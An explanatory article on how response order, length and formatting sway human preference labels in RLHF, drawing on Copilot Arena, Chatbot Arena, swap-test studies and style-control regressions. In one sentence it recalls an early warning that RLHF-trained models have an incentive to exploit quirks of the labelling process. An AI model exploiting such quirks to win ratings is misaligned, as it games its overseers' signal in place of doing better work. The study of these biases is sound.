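# How the presentation of candidate responses shifts human choices in preference comparisons

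## How preference comparisons are collected and used

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. At that stage, it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers make it useful in a second phase of training, which relies partly on human choices. People read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers train the model towards the kind of response people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each such judgement is a pairwise comparison, the person who makes it is an annotator (a paid rater or a user who votes), and the recorded choice is a preference label.

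Annotators choose between responses shown on a screen in some order. One response may be twice as long as the other or have headings and bold type, and there may be a note beside them. If these features change which response an annotator chooses, they also change the label the model learns from.

### From one prompt to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the standard procedure. It starts with a prompt, which for InstructGPT came from either a customer or one of about 40 contractors. Developers then collect responses, though their sources differ. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers drew summaries of Reddit posts from the model in training, its starting version, human-written references and baselines. Meta took its two responses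 from two different models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

The annotator then chooses a response and often records more than that choice. Llama 3's annotators rated the strength of their preference on four levels, from marginally to significantly better, and could then edit the winning response. Developers who collect graded preferences still tend to reduce them to a winner and a loser before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

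When several people judge the same pair, researchers also have to merge their answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a public dataset from Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) sent each pair to three to five annotators, kept the three answers closest to one another and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three answers differed widely and a further 22% of samples whose average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

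The labels go into a reward model, which takes one prompt and one response and returns a number. To get from numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Suppose A scores one point more than B. Since e^(−1) is about 0.368, and 1 divided by 1.368 is about 0.73, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, the original score gap. The gap between two scores always equals the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A gap of zero means an even contest, and a gap of 2 means an 88% win rate. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement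 Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that comparisons can reveal only the gaps between scores.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. This penalty is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen response's score is one point higher, and 1.31 when it is one point lower. Each label therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, just as strongly when the annotator chose for a bad reason.

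In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This step can amplify patterns in the labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to apply the method to language models, warned that models trained this way have an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

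Developers then repeat the cycle with the improved model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches and more than a million comparisons. As the models got better, the share of pairs that annotators judged nearly equal rose sharply. The display can shift choices most in these pairs. If a feature of the screen adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing one response, that response's win rate rises from 50% to 55% when the two are otherwise evenly matched, but only from 95.3% to 96.1% when it already leads by 3 in log-odds.

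### What the annotator sees

Lambert calls the design of comparison interfaces "more of an art than a science", because nobody has closely studied how small changes in them affect users. He notes, for example, that people can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Published projects have also made different choices about several other parts of the display.

Collecting a preference comparison involves choosing which pair of responses to show. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, generated 100 candidate pairs for each participant and used a language model to pick the 15 in which memory made the largest difference. Each response must then be placed on the left or right, or at the top or bottom. Many projects assign these positions at random, which is called order randomisation.

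Language models write in markdown, which marks bold type with a pair of asterisks on either side of a word. The guidelines of Wang and colleagues required the annotation tool to render markdown, and they ranked formatting third among the criteria, below following instructions and correctness and above clarity. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), annotators were told to ignore the asterisks, which stayed visible in their spreadsheet, so the same two responses would have looked quite different in the two projects.

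The spreadsheet also cut off some of the longer responses until the annotator expanded the cell. The interface in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed each response in its own panel, which scrolled if the text didn't fit. In both cases, an annotator in a hurry could judge a long response by its opening alone.

Whether annotators can record a tie depends on the options the form offers. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option, to discourage annotators from avoiding a decision, and told them to prefer the shorter of two responses that were otherwise equal. This rule builds a preference for shorter responses into the labels. Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, has one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. In fourteen pairs that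 were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. A form without that button would have recorded those extra rejections as ties or as wins for one model.

What appears on the screen besides the responses varies most. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) showed annotators, alongside the candidate responses, reference notes and an analysis of the user's intent written by the model in training. The aim was to ground judgements in accurate information, but the annotators also saw the model's own framing while grading its responses. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising inside responses, has a cleaner design for studying such additions. People judged the same pairs with and without a label, so any difference between the two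 sets of choices can be attributed to the label.

### Paid raters, arenas and products

Paid annotation gives the developer the most control. InstructGPT's contractors passed a screening test, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They usually judged answers to prompts written by other people, so they had to guess what the writer wanted, and they skipped a prompt if they could not tell. The developer can also have several people judge the same pair to measure how often they agree.

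An arena gives up most of that control to collect more votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors type any prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models side by side and vote without a rubric. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It pairs models of similar strength more often and ranks them by the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score for each model rather than each response. Analysts can add terms to the formula, such as one for the slot. Because visitors bring their own prompts, two people seldom judge the same pair of answers.

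Comparisons collected inside a product interrupt users in the middle of a task. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks them to choose one. Lambert reproduces an example from his own use in which the two answers hardly differed in content. He adds that companies may train on these choices or may only use them to compare models.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a code editor extension that collects preference comparisons from programmers by showing two suggested completions, one above the other. Tab accepts the upper one, Shift+Tab accepts the lower, and users who want neither keep typing. Pilot users found it confusing when only part of the upper suggestion appeared in grey preview text, so the designers repeated its first line to make the two look alike. They also randomised the order, but accepting the lower completion still takes two keys instead of one.

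Developers can also ask a language model, instead of a person, which response is better. The display also affects these judges, often more strongly than it affects people. In data from Wang and colleagues, human annotators preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, while Wang and colleagues cite a position bias of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. The comparison is rough, since stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Model judges can also favour different responses than people do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic evaluators picked the personalised response much more often than the users did. Evidence about model judges is therefore a poor guide to how a display affects people.

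### What counts as a presentation effect

A presentation effect is a change in people's choices caused by how the responses look or are worded, when what they convey stays the same. It is measured by showing a pair of responses to many people in one form and to a similar group in another, then comparing the log-odds that response A wins. Hypothetically, if A won 50 times out of 100 in the first form and 60 out of 100 in the second, the effect would be about 0.41. Such an effect isn't necessarily a mistake, since a reader may have good reason to prefer a clear layout.

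People also change their choices when the display stays the same. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 58.6% where the first preference had been slight, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and 73.9% where it had been strong. The sample is small. Scores for single responses can vary more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites an annotator who gave the same neutral answer to a question about Kanye West 87 points once and 54 another time. Random error of this kind favors neither response, so it averages out over enough votes, but a presentation effect remains if everyone sees the same display.

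Annotators can disagree with one another even when each is consistent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and annotators in *TaP* (2025), who could also declare a tie, agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for their raw labels and 0.878 after removing outliers and undecided pairs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement does not rule out a presentation effect, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of clean labels. If annotators share a preference for longer responses, agreement goes up, and a filter that discards outliers will remove the dissenters and leave that preference in the data.

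How a presentation effect influences training depends mainly on whether its cause is in the reward model's input. Length and bold type are part of the response, so a reward model can learn to score them. A response's position and any attached note are part of the display, and a reward model that scores one response at a time never receives them. If positions are assigned at random, a preference for the left-hand response only adds noise to such a model's training data. If one system's responses always appear second, the effect of position can lead the model to score their wording too high or too low. Some reward models read both responses together, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, and can learn the effect of position directly. When Wang and colleagues trained models of this type, they added copies of the data with the two responses swapped.

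Formatting belongs partly to the text and partly to the display. Depending on the screen, an annotator may have seen asterisks as bold type or as stray punctuation, but the reward model receives the asterisks in either case.

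## Position and order of the two responses

When two responses are shown together, their positions on the screen may give one of them an advantage. Researchers call this position bias, but the term covers three different causes. People may favour a position itself, such as the left side. They may also favour a response because of when they read it. Someone who finds the upper response good enough may stop reading, and someone who reads both may remember the later one better. Finally, one choice may take less effort, as when accepting the upper response takes one key press and accepting the lower takes two.

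These causes can favour different responses. Reading order can favour the response read first, because people may stop early, or the one read last, because it is fresher in memory. A difference in effort favours only the response that is easier to choose. A developer can remove that difference by redesigning the form, but people will still read one response before the other.

### An order term for the Bradley–Terry model

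Davidson and Beaver (1977), in *On Extending the Bradley–Terry Model to Incorporate Within-Pair Order Effects*, gave a way to measure the combined advantage. Let s be the score gap r(A) − r(B). The order term d is an amount of log-odds that goes to whichever response comes first:

log-odds that A wins = s + d, when A comes first

log-odds that A wins = s − d, when A comes second

A positive d favours the first response and a negative d favours the second. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.85 and 0. Half their difference, 0.42, is d. Their average, also 0.42, is s, which means A would win about 60% of the time without the order effect.

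This calculation needs both orders. If A always comes first, researchers can estimate only the sum s + d from the votes, however many they collect, because a slightly better response and a slightly favoured slot produce the same result. To separate the two, researchers can run a swap test, which shows the same pair again with the responses exchanged, or assign the slots at random. Random assignment does not reveal d for any single pair, but over thousands of pairs the better responses appear in each slot about equally often, so any remaining preference for one slot must come from the display.

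### The upper suggestion in Copilot Arena

The largest position effect in people's choices between AI responses comes from *Copilot Arena*, a study of code suggestions in an editor. Users chose the upper of two suggestions 86% of the time, though the extension showed neither until both were ready. The study collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 programmers over three months.

Differences in quality cannot explain the upper suggestion's 86% win rate, because the slots were assigned at random. Without a position effect, the upper suggestion would have won about half of the votes, and chance would rarely have moved its share by more than a percentage point (somewhat more, since each user cast about seven votes and one person's votes resemble each other). For two equally good suggestions, an 86% win rate means a d of about 1.8. Position mattered far more than which model wrote the suggestion, since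 the best and worst of the ten models differed by only 0.22 in fitted score. The statistical model used to fit those scores had no order term, which roughly halves the fitted gaps when d is this large, but even a gap of 0.44 would be a quarter of d.

The designers suspected that users were pressing Tab, the key for the upper suggestion, out of habit, so they checked how long users took to choose. The median was 6 seconds for the upper suggestion and 9 seconds for the lower. They concluded that 6 seconds was too long for an automatic keystroke.

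The designers then tested whether people who chose the lower suggestion had spent the 3 extra seconds comparing the two. If so, they should have taken longer when the suggestions were hard to tell apart. The designers measured similarity with the Levenshtein ratio, which is based on how many single-character edits turn one text into the other. They left out code comments and pairs that were identical or very dissimilar. Decision time rose with similarity among users who chose the lower suggestion, but not among those who chose the upper one.

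These results make it unlikely that users choose the upper suggestion purely by reflex, but users may still stop reading early. Six seconds is enough to read a few lines of code and decide that they are good enough. Someone who reads only the upper suggestion would not take longer when the lower one is similar, and the designers found this pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret the overall median of 7 seconds as a sign that users considered both suggestions. Their similarity test makes that doubtful for the 86% of votes that went to the upper one.

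The timings also can't rule out an effect of the key. A user might read both suggestions, find them equally good and press the easier key. Separating the causes would take an experiment in which Tab accepts the lower suggestion for half of the users. If those users still chose the upper suggestion 70% of the time, the log-odds of choosing it would drop from 1.82 to 0.85. Half of that difference, 0.48, would be the effect of the key, and the average of the two values, 1.33, would be the combined effect of slot and reading order. The designers could separate slot from reading order by showing the lower suggestion a moment before the upper one.

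Earlier observations of programmers make stopping early plausible. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that normally offers one suggestion at a time. When programmers knew what they wanted to write, they checked whether the suggestion matched it and pressed Tab, sometimes within a fraction of a second. When they were unsure how to proceed, they could open a separate pane with up to ten suggestions and read several carefully. The *Copilot Arena* extension is closer to the quick way of working, because it shows its suggestions in the file where a person is typing, half a second after a pause. Users who had worked with such an assistant before were also in the habit of pressing Tab.

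The 86% describes only people who accepted a suggestion. Over the three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and even if every vote accounts for two of them, about half of one percent led to a vote. An earlier count had a much higher rate, about 10,000 votes from about 100,000 suggestions, but most suggestions drew no vote in either count. A programmer who dislikes the upper suggestion may keep typing without looking at the lower one, and the votes don't record that case. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a programmer who has read both suggestions prefers the upper one 86% of the time.

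That earlier count comes from a 2024 blog post by Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, when 82% of accepted suggestions were the upper one. The post also gives separate results for two models, which allow a rough test of whether d is the same for every pair. Users chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 86.7% of votes when it was on top and 23.4% when it was below. For Gemini Flash, the figures were 85% and 12.8%. The formulas above give a d of 1.53 for Sonnet and 1.83 for Gemini Flash, each against its usual opponents.

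Sonnet's lead over Gemini Flash in log-odds was 0.14 in the top slot and 0.73 in the bottom slot, but it would be about the same in both if d were a fixed quantity. One explanation is that people accept an adequate upper suggestion whichever model wrote it, and move down only when the lower one is clearly worth the extra effort. If so, votes for the lower suggestion carry more information about quality. The evidence is weak, though, because the post gives no margins of error for these percentages and the two models may have faced different opponents.

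### When better responses may sit in one slot

In Wang and colleagues' data, the lean is much smaller and runs in the opposite direction, towards the second response. Their annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. With roughly 9,100 pairs, chance alone would produce a gap of about one point, so it does not explain the 5.1-point gap. If the two slots held equally good responses, d would be about −0.13 with ties excluded.

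Stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues also suggested that annotators may have given extra weight to what they read last. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each response separately on a five-point scale, and these ratings favored Response 2 too, with a higher rating in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1.

This suggests that the second slot did hold better responses, but the same annotators gave the ratings just before they chose, with both responses in front of them. If reading a response last makes it look better, it could raise that response's rating as well as its chance of winning. The two measures were closely correlated (0.90), as one would expect under either explanation.

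The strength of the preferences also does not show whether order or quality caused the gap. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, where Response 2 led by 18.5% to 14.8%, but a small order effect and a small difference in quality would both show up mainly in close pairs. *JEV versus LLMs*, a 2026 study of automated judges, makes the general point that a single-order design confounds position bias with a real imbalance between the slots. Showing even a few hundred of these pairs again with the responses swapped would have distinguished the two.

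### What an even split can hide

A lean towards one slot is a poor measure of how many choices the slot decides. Imagine that an annotator judges every pair twice, once in each order. In a share a of the pairs, the first slot wins both times. In a share b, the second slot wins both times. In all other pairs the same response wins in both orders, so the first slot wins exactly once. The first slot's overall share of wins is then

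a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 0.5 + (a − b)/2.

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes in the swap test. It equals a + b, where a is the share of pairs in which the first slot wins in both orders and b is the share in which the second slot does. The flip rate is therefore at least the difference between a and b, which is twice the distance between the first slot's win share and 50%. When the first slot wins 86% of the time, that distance is 36 points, so at least 72% of pairs must flip.

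The upper response would get 86% of the votes if 72% of voters chose it regardless of its content and the other 28% compared the two responses and split evenly between the slots. The true flip rate could be higher than 72%, because some voters may favour the lower slot and partly cancel out those who favour the upper one. If every pair were evenly matched and each judgement independent, the flip rate would be about 76%, with a d of 1.8.

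The bound gives only the minimum share of pairs that order decides, and that minimum is zero when each slot wins half the time. If annotators always choose the first slot in 20% of pairs and the second in another 20%, and the remaining pairs split evenly, each slot wins half the time even though order decides 40% of the pairs. This can happen when some annotators stop reading early and others remember the last response best, or when the effect changes direction between kinds of question.

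*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reruns comparisons from political science with models as judges. Swapping the order of the two statements changed the model's choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, the model leaned towards the second statement by 0.036 on a probability scale, while in the other it leaned towards the first statement by only 0.003. Measuring only this lean would have missed the position effects in the second study. Repeating identical requests changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so most of the flips came from the order.

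*BayesJudge* (2026) reports counts for a and b from automated judges comparing summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the summary shown first in both orders for 38 pairs and the one shown second in both orders for 68, so 76 of these 106 flips cancelled out of the lean. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the counts were 1 and 794, so the lean reflected nearly all the flips.

### Swap tests with people

People change their minds even when nothing on the screen changes, as the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would flip on half of all pairs without any position effect. The flip rate in a swap test therefore reflects both order effects and inconsistency, and separating them requires also showing some pairs twice in the same order. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures repetition stability, position consistency and fairness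 between slots separately, but for 15 model judges, not for people.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had human annotators compare 30 models in ten Indian languages, mostly on questions about health, finance and local culture. Workers judged pairs of answers on a smartphone, could declare a tie and had to record a spoken reason for each choice. The researchers placed every model equally often in each position. They also repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, about 1,970 in total, ranging from 132 in Marathi to 380 in Hindi. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and neither position won noticeably more often.

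If under 10% of verdicts changed for any reason, position can't have changed more than that. This is the best evidence that position can have a small effect on human choices. But each verdict was the majority vote of three workers, so individual workers may have switched more often. For example, if all three agree on a pair and each independently has a 15% chance of switching after the swap, the majority would change only about 6% of the time. With one vote per pair, the recorded choice would change 15% of the time.

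The choice of pairs and the option to call a tie also made verdicts less likely to change. The models ranged from GPT-4o, which was among the best in many languages, to Llama 2 7B, which scored at the bottom in all of them, so many pairs had an obvious winner. Workers could call a tie when answers were equally bad, and they picked a winner only 53% of the time when they judged that both answers contained made-up claims. A tie that stays a tie counts as an unchanged verdict. Without that option, workers would have had to pick a winner in the pairs where position has the most influence.

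Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, measured individual choices instead. They recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of three. Each group judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, once in each order, for 30 comparisons in all. Workers had to open System A's answer with a double click, then System B's, before picking one. The screen showed no option for a tie.

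Koo and colleagues counted a pair as biased if the same position won in both orders. They calculated the share of biased pairs for each position and reported only the larger one, which was 20%, or 3 pairs in 15. The flip rate is therefore between 20% and 40%, depending on how often the other position won twice. A worker choosing at random would pick each position twice on about 25% of pairs, and so flip on about half of them.

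A careful judge unaffected by order would score close to zero, so a score of 20%, though below the random baseline, doesn't rule out an influence of order. Nor does it prove that order changed a fifth of the choices, because inconsistent workers also change their choices between the two versions of a pair. Workers' judgements did vary. The model rankings derived from the choices of workers in the same group overlapped by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate task, six workers who ranked 13 answers to each question overlapped by 0.54 with one another and by 0.44 with the rankings of automated judges. Workers also saw both versions of a pair within one task, and anyone who recognised a repeat could have copied their earlier choice, which would lower the flip rate.

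Koo and colleagues also used the same design, with another 75 workers for each test, but left the answers in place and moved a sentence instead. When the sentence falsely claimed that 85% of people believed one of the systems was better, workers chose the answer it favoured both times in 47% of pairs. An irrelevant remark, such as one about a system liking apples and oranges, had the same result in 35% of pairs. Random choice would again give 25%. The false majority opinion had much more influence than answer position, for which the figure was 20%. Length had hardly any influence in the same data, where the longer or shorter answers, whichever did better, won 52% of choices.

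### The studies side by side

Position also appears to have no effect in votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that shows two anonymous answers side by side (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 decisive votes from the arena. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of them, and they concluded that position bias is negligible.

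They also noted that the even split is consistent with the balanced construction of the published dataset. If the people who prepared the data reassigned the labels A and B at random, the split would be about 50% even if every visitor had voted for the answer on the left. Label A won 49.6% of votes even in the mode that pairs a large model with a small one, so chance probably decided the labels at some point, either on the screen or afterwards. The even split is evidence about how position affects voters only if label A always meant the same place on their screens. *Copilot Arena*, by contrast, logged which model was on top for every vote.

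The table applies the bound to each study. The win shares exclude ties. The range for Koo and colleagues is calculated from the largest biased share, 20%.

| Study | How people chose | Share won by the first slot | Minimum flip rate from that share | Flip rate in a swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Copilot Arena* | One key for the upper suggestion, two for the lower, or keep typing | 86% | 72% | No swap test |
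| Arena, earlier votes | Same extension | 82% | 64% | No swap test |
| Wang and colleagues | Rated both responses, then chose on a scale without a tie | 46.7% | 6.5%, if the slots held equally good responses | No swap test |
| Watts and colleagues | Chose on a phone, with a tie option and a spoken reason | About 50% | Near 0% | Under 10%, for majority verdicts |
| Koo and colleagues | Opened A, then B, then picked one | 40% to 60% | 0% to 20% | 20% to 40%, for individuals |
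| Zilinskas and colleagues | Voted between two answers side by side | 49.94% | 0.1%, if side A was a place on the screen | No swap test |

### Why the interfaces differ so much

The results range from almost no lean to 86%, which is too wide a range to attribute to a general human preference for the first option. Much of the variation probably comes from whether the task made people read both responses. Koo and colleagues had workers open each answer in turn. Wang and colleagues asked for ratings of both responses on several qualities, then a written justification for the preference. Watts and colleagues had workers explain their choices aloud, and the workers spent about five minutes on each item. Programmers using the extension took a median of seven seconds and didn't have to read the lower suggestion.

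Paid annotators and programmers also had different reasons for choosing. Annotators are paid to compare responses, whereas a programmer wants usable code, and reading a second suggestion takes time even if it turns out slightly better. It is sensible for a programmer to take the first acceptable suggestion, but the resulting preference label looks the same as one from a careful comparison. In *Copilot Arena*, the upper suggestion was quicker to choose, and programmers saw it first and could accept it with a single familiar key, so all three causes favoured it. In the paid tasks, choosing either response took about the same effort.

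The display shifts choices most when the two responses are close in quality, so a study in which most pairs have an obvious winner will find few flips. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in model judges, whose position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the two solutions and only weakly on the length of the texts in the prompt. If the same holds for people, a flip rate measured on one set of models may underestimate the rate for a later set whose responses are harder to tell apart.

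In *BayesJudge*, all three automated judges leaned towards the second summary, with order terms of −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35, while the programmers leaned towards the first suggestion. As the spread among the three judges also illustrates, position effects depend on the combination of judge and task. A developer who wants to know the d of an annotation form therefore has to measure it on that form, with the people who will use it and with responses as close in quality as those they will compare. Repeating a small share of pairs in the swapped order, and another share in the original order, would be enough to separate the effect of order from ordinary inconsistency.

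## Length and formatting in large sets of votes

Assigning slots at random cancels the advantage of a position, because every model appears in each slot about equally often, but it doesn't remove the effect of length or formatting. A model that writes long answers full of bold type does so in either slot, so any advantage this brings becomes part of the model's score.

Arenas have collected hundreds of thousands of votes on responses that differ in length and layout, which can be used to estimate how much these features affect people's choices. Analysts can check whether the longer or more heavily formatted response wins more often than expected from the models' scores. These estimates are associations because nobody varied the responses on purpose, so they can mix the effects of length and formatting with the effects of anything that tends to accompany those features.

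### How style control works

Researchers first built the correction for length for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two models' answers. Its scores rise with the length of the answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's choices with a term for the difference in length, and used it to estimate how often each model would win if both answers were equally long. The length term is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how large such differences usually are. The function levels off at 1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a difference of three gives 0.995, so making an already much longer answer even longer hardly changes the estimate.

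LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how far the two responses differ on one feature: length in tokens (the word pieces that language models process), headers, bold elements or lists. Each γ is a weight that the regression estimates from the votes at the same time as the model scores. If response A has a tokens and response B has b, the length term starts from the relative difference

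(a − b) / (a + b).

The relative length difference between two responses is the difference in their token counts divided by the sum of those counts. It is 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. The gap is 20 tokens in both pairs, but readers would notice it only in the short pair. The measure is cruder for counts that are often zero, such as the number of lists, because one list against none and twenty lists against none both give a value of 1.

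The last step in style control rescales each relative difference so that one unit is one standard deviation. Each coefficient γ is then the change in log-odds associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in its feature, with the model scores and other features held fixed. The score r(A) is then an estimate of how well model A would do if its responses matched its opponents' in length and formatting.

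LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the markdown features alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that a response one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56.2% chance in an otherwise even contest. A response with one standard deviation more lists would win such a contest 50.8% of the time. Adding the markdown features to the regression barely changes the length coefficient, but adding length cuts the list coefficient by almost three quarters. Longer responses contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the list coefficient includes much of length's association with winning. LMSYS concluded that length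 was the dominant style factor and that the markdown features were secondary.

### Which models moved

Five of the models in LMSYS's comparison shared sixth place on the ordinary leaderboard, which gives the same rank to models whose scores are too close to separate. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to ninth, GPT-4o-mini fell to eleventh and Grok-2-mini fell to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

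The post's summary lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its results show no change in the model's overall rank when all four features are controlled. In a separate ranking based on hard prompts, Llama rose only from fourth to third. GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh in that ranking, a larger drop than it had overall, and Claude 3 Opus climbed from fourteenth to seventh.

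How far a model's score falls after adjusting for length depends on the length coefficient and the usual gap in length between its responses and its opponents' responses. If a model's responses were typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' and the coefficient were 0.249, length would account for about 0.25 log-odds of its advantage. Arenas report scores on a scale where a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, so the adjustment would lower the model's score by about 43 points.

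The feature with the largest coefficient isn't always the one that changes a particular model's rank most. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to fourteenth, while controlling for markdown alone moved it to eighth. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from tenth to eighth with length controlled, fell to thirteenth with markdown controlled, and stayed tenth with both. A style-controlled rank therefore depends on which features are controlled, and another reasonable list of features may produce a different order.

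LMSYS said it would extend the method to every category of prompt. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, from when an early version of Grok 3 ranked first, has a separate column for style-controlled ranks, where that model is third. The arena also added controls for the number of emoji and the tone of the response, described in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025). A Gemini model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell with the new controls, and Claude 3.7 rose.

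Very positive responses won 64% of their contests with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to insult them as a joke. This illustrates a general problem with these win rates, because tone varies with the kind of request, and a response in the tone the user asked for is a better response. The win rates also don't account for which models tend to write in each tone, though the regression behind the adjusted ranking does include model scores.

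Other arenas now adjust for style too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes style control in its ranking method. The French government's arena, Compar:IA, applies it by default. Arena still published raw and style-controlled rankings side by side in July 2026.

### Thirteen features in French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues later did a similar analysis with more features, using votes from the Compar:IA arena. The previous section described their test for position effects, but most of the study concerns length, formatting and language. They took the arena's July 2026 release and kept French-language conversations in which the user picked a winner, which left 137,293 votes. The formatting analysis uses 137,113 of these, covering 116 models with at least 100 votes each.

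Users can keep talking to the two models after voting, and 11.2% of the conversations continued. To measure only what voters had seen when they voted, the researchers removed those later turns and any hidden reasoning that a model had produced before its visible answer.

They measured thirteen features of each response:

- five kinds of formatting: bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji
- length in tokens
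- three readability formulas and two measures of sentence length
- two measures of vocabulary variety

One vocabulary measure is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. The other measure, MATTR, averages the same ratio across 50-word windows that slide along the text, so it depends much less on length.

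Zilinskas and colleagues used a regression of the same form as LMSYS's but measured the gap between two responses differently. They standardised the raw difference, so 520 tokens against 500 counts the same as 40 against 20. They warn against comparing their coefficients directly with LMSYS's.

The table gives the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation. The first two columns of results use the 137,113 votes. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with every measurement available.

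| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| MATTR | – | – | +16.8% |

A percentage increase in the odds of winning corresponds to a smaller increase in the chance of winning. Two evenly matched responses have odds of 1 to 1, so each wins 50% of the time. If one has one standard deviation more bold type than the other, its odds rise by 11% to 1.11 to 1, and it would win 52.6% of the time (1.11 divided by 2.11). The 19.0% estimate gives 54.3%, and the 8.3% estimate for length gives 52.0%.

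The smaller set of votes doesn't explain the fall in the bold estimate from 19.0% to 11.0%. When the researchers refit the formatting-only regression on that smaller set, the estimate was 20.4%, so adding length and language features to the regression nearly halves it.

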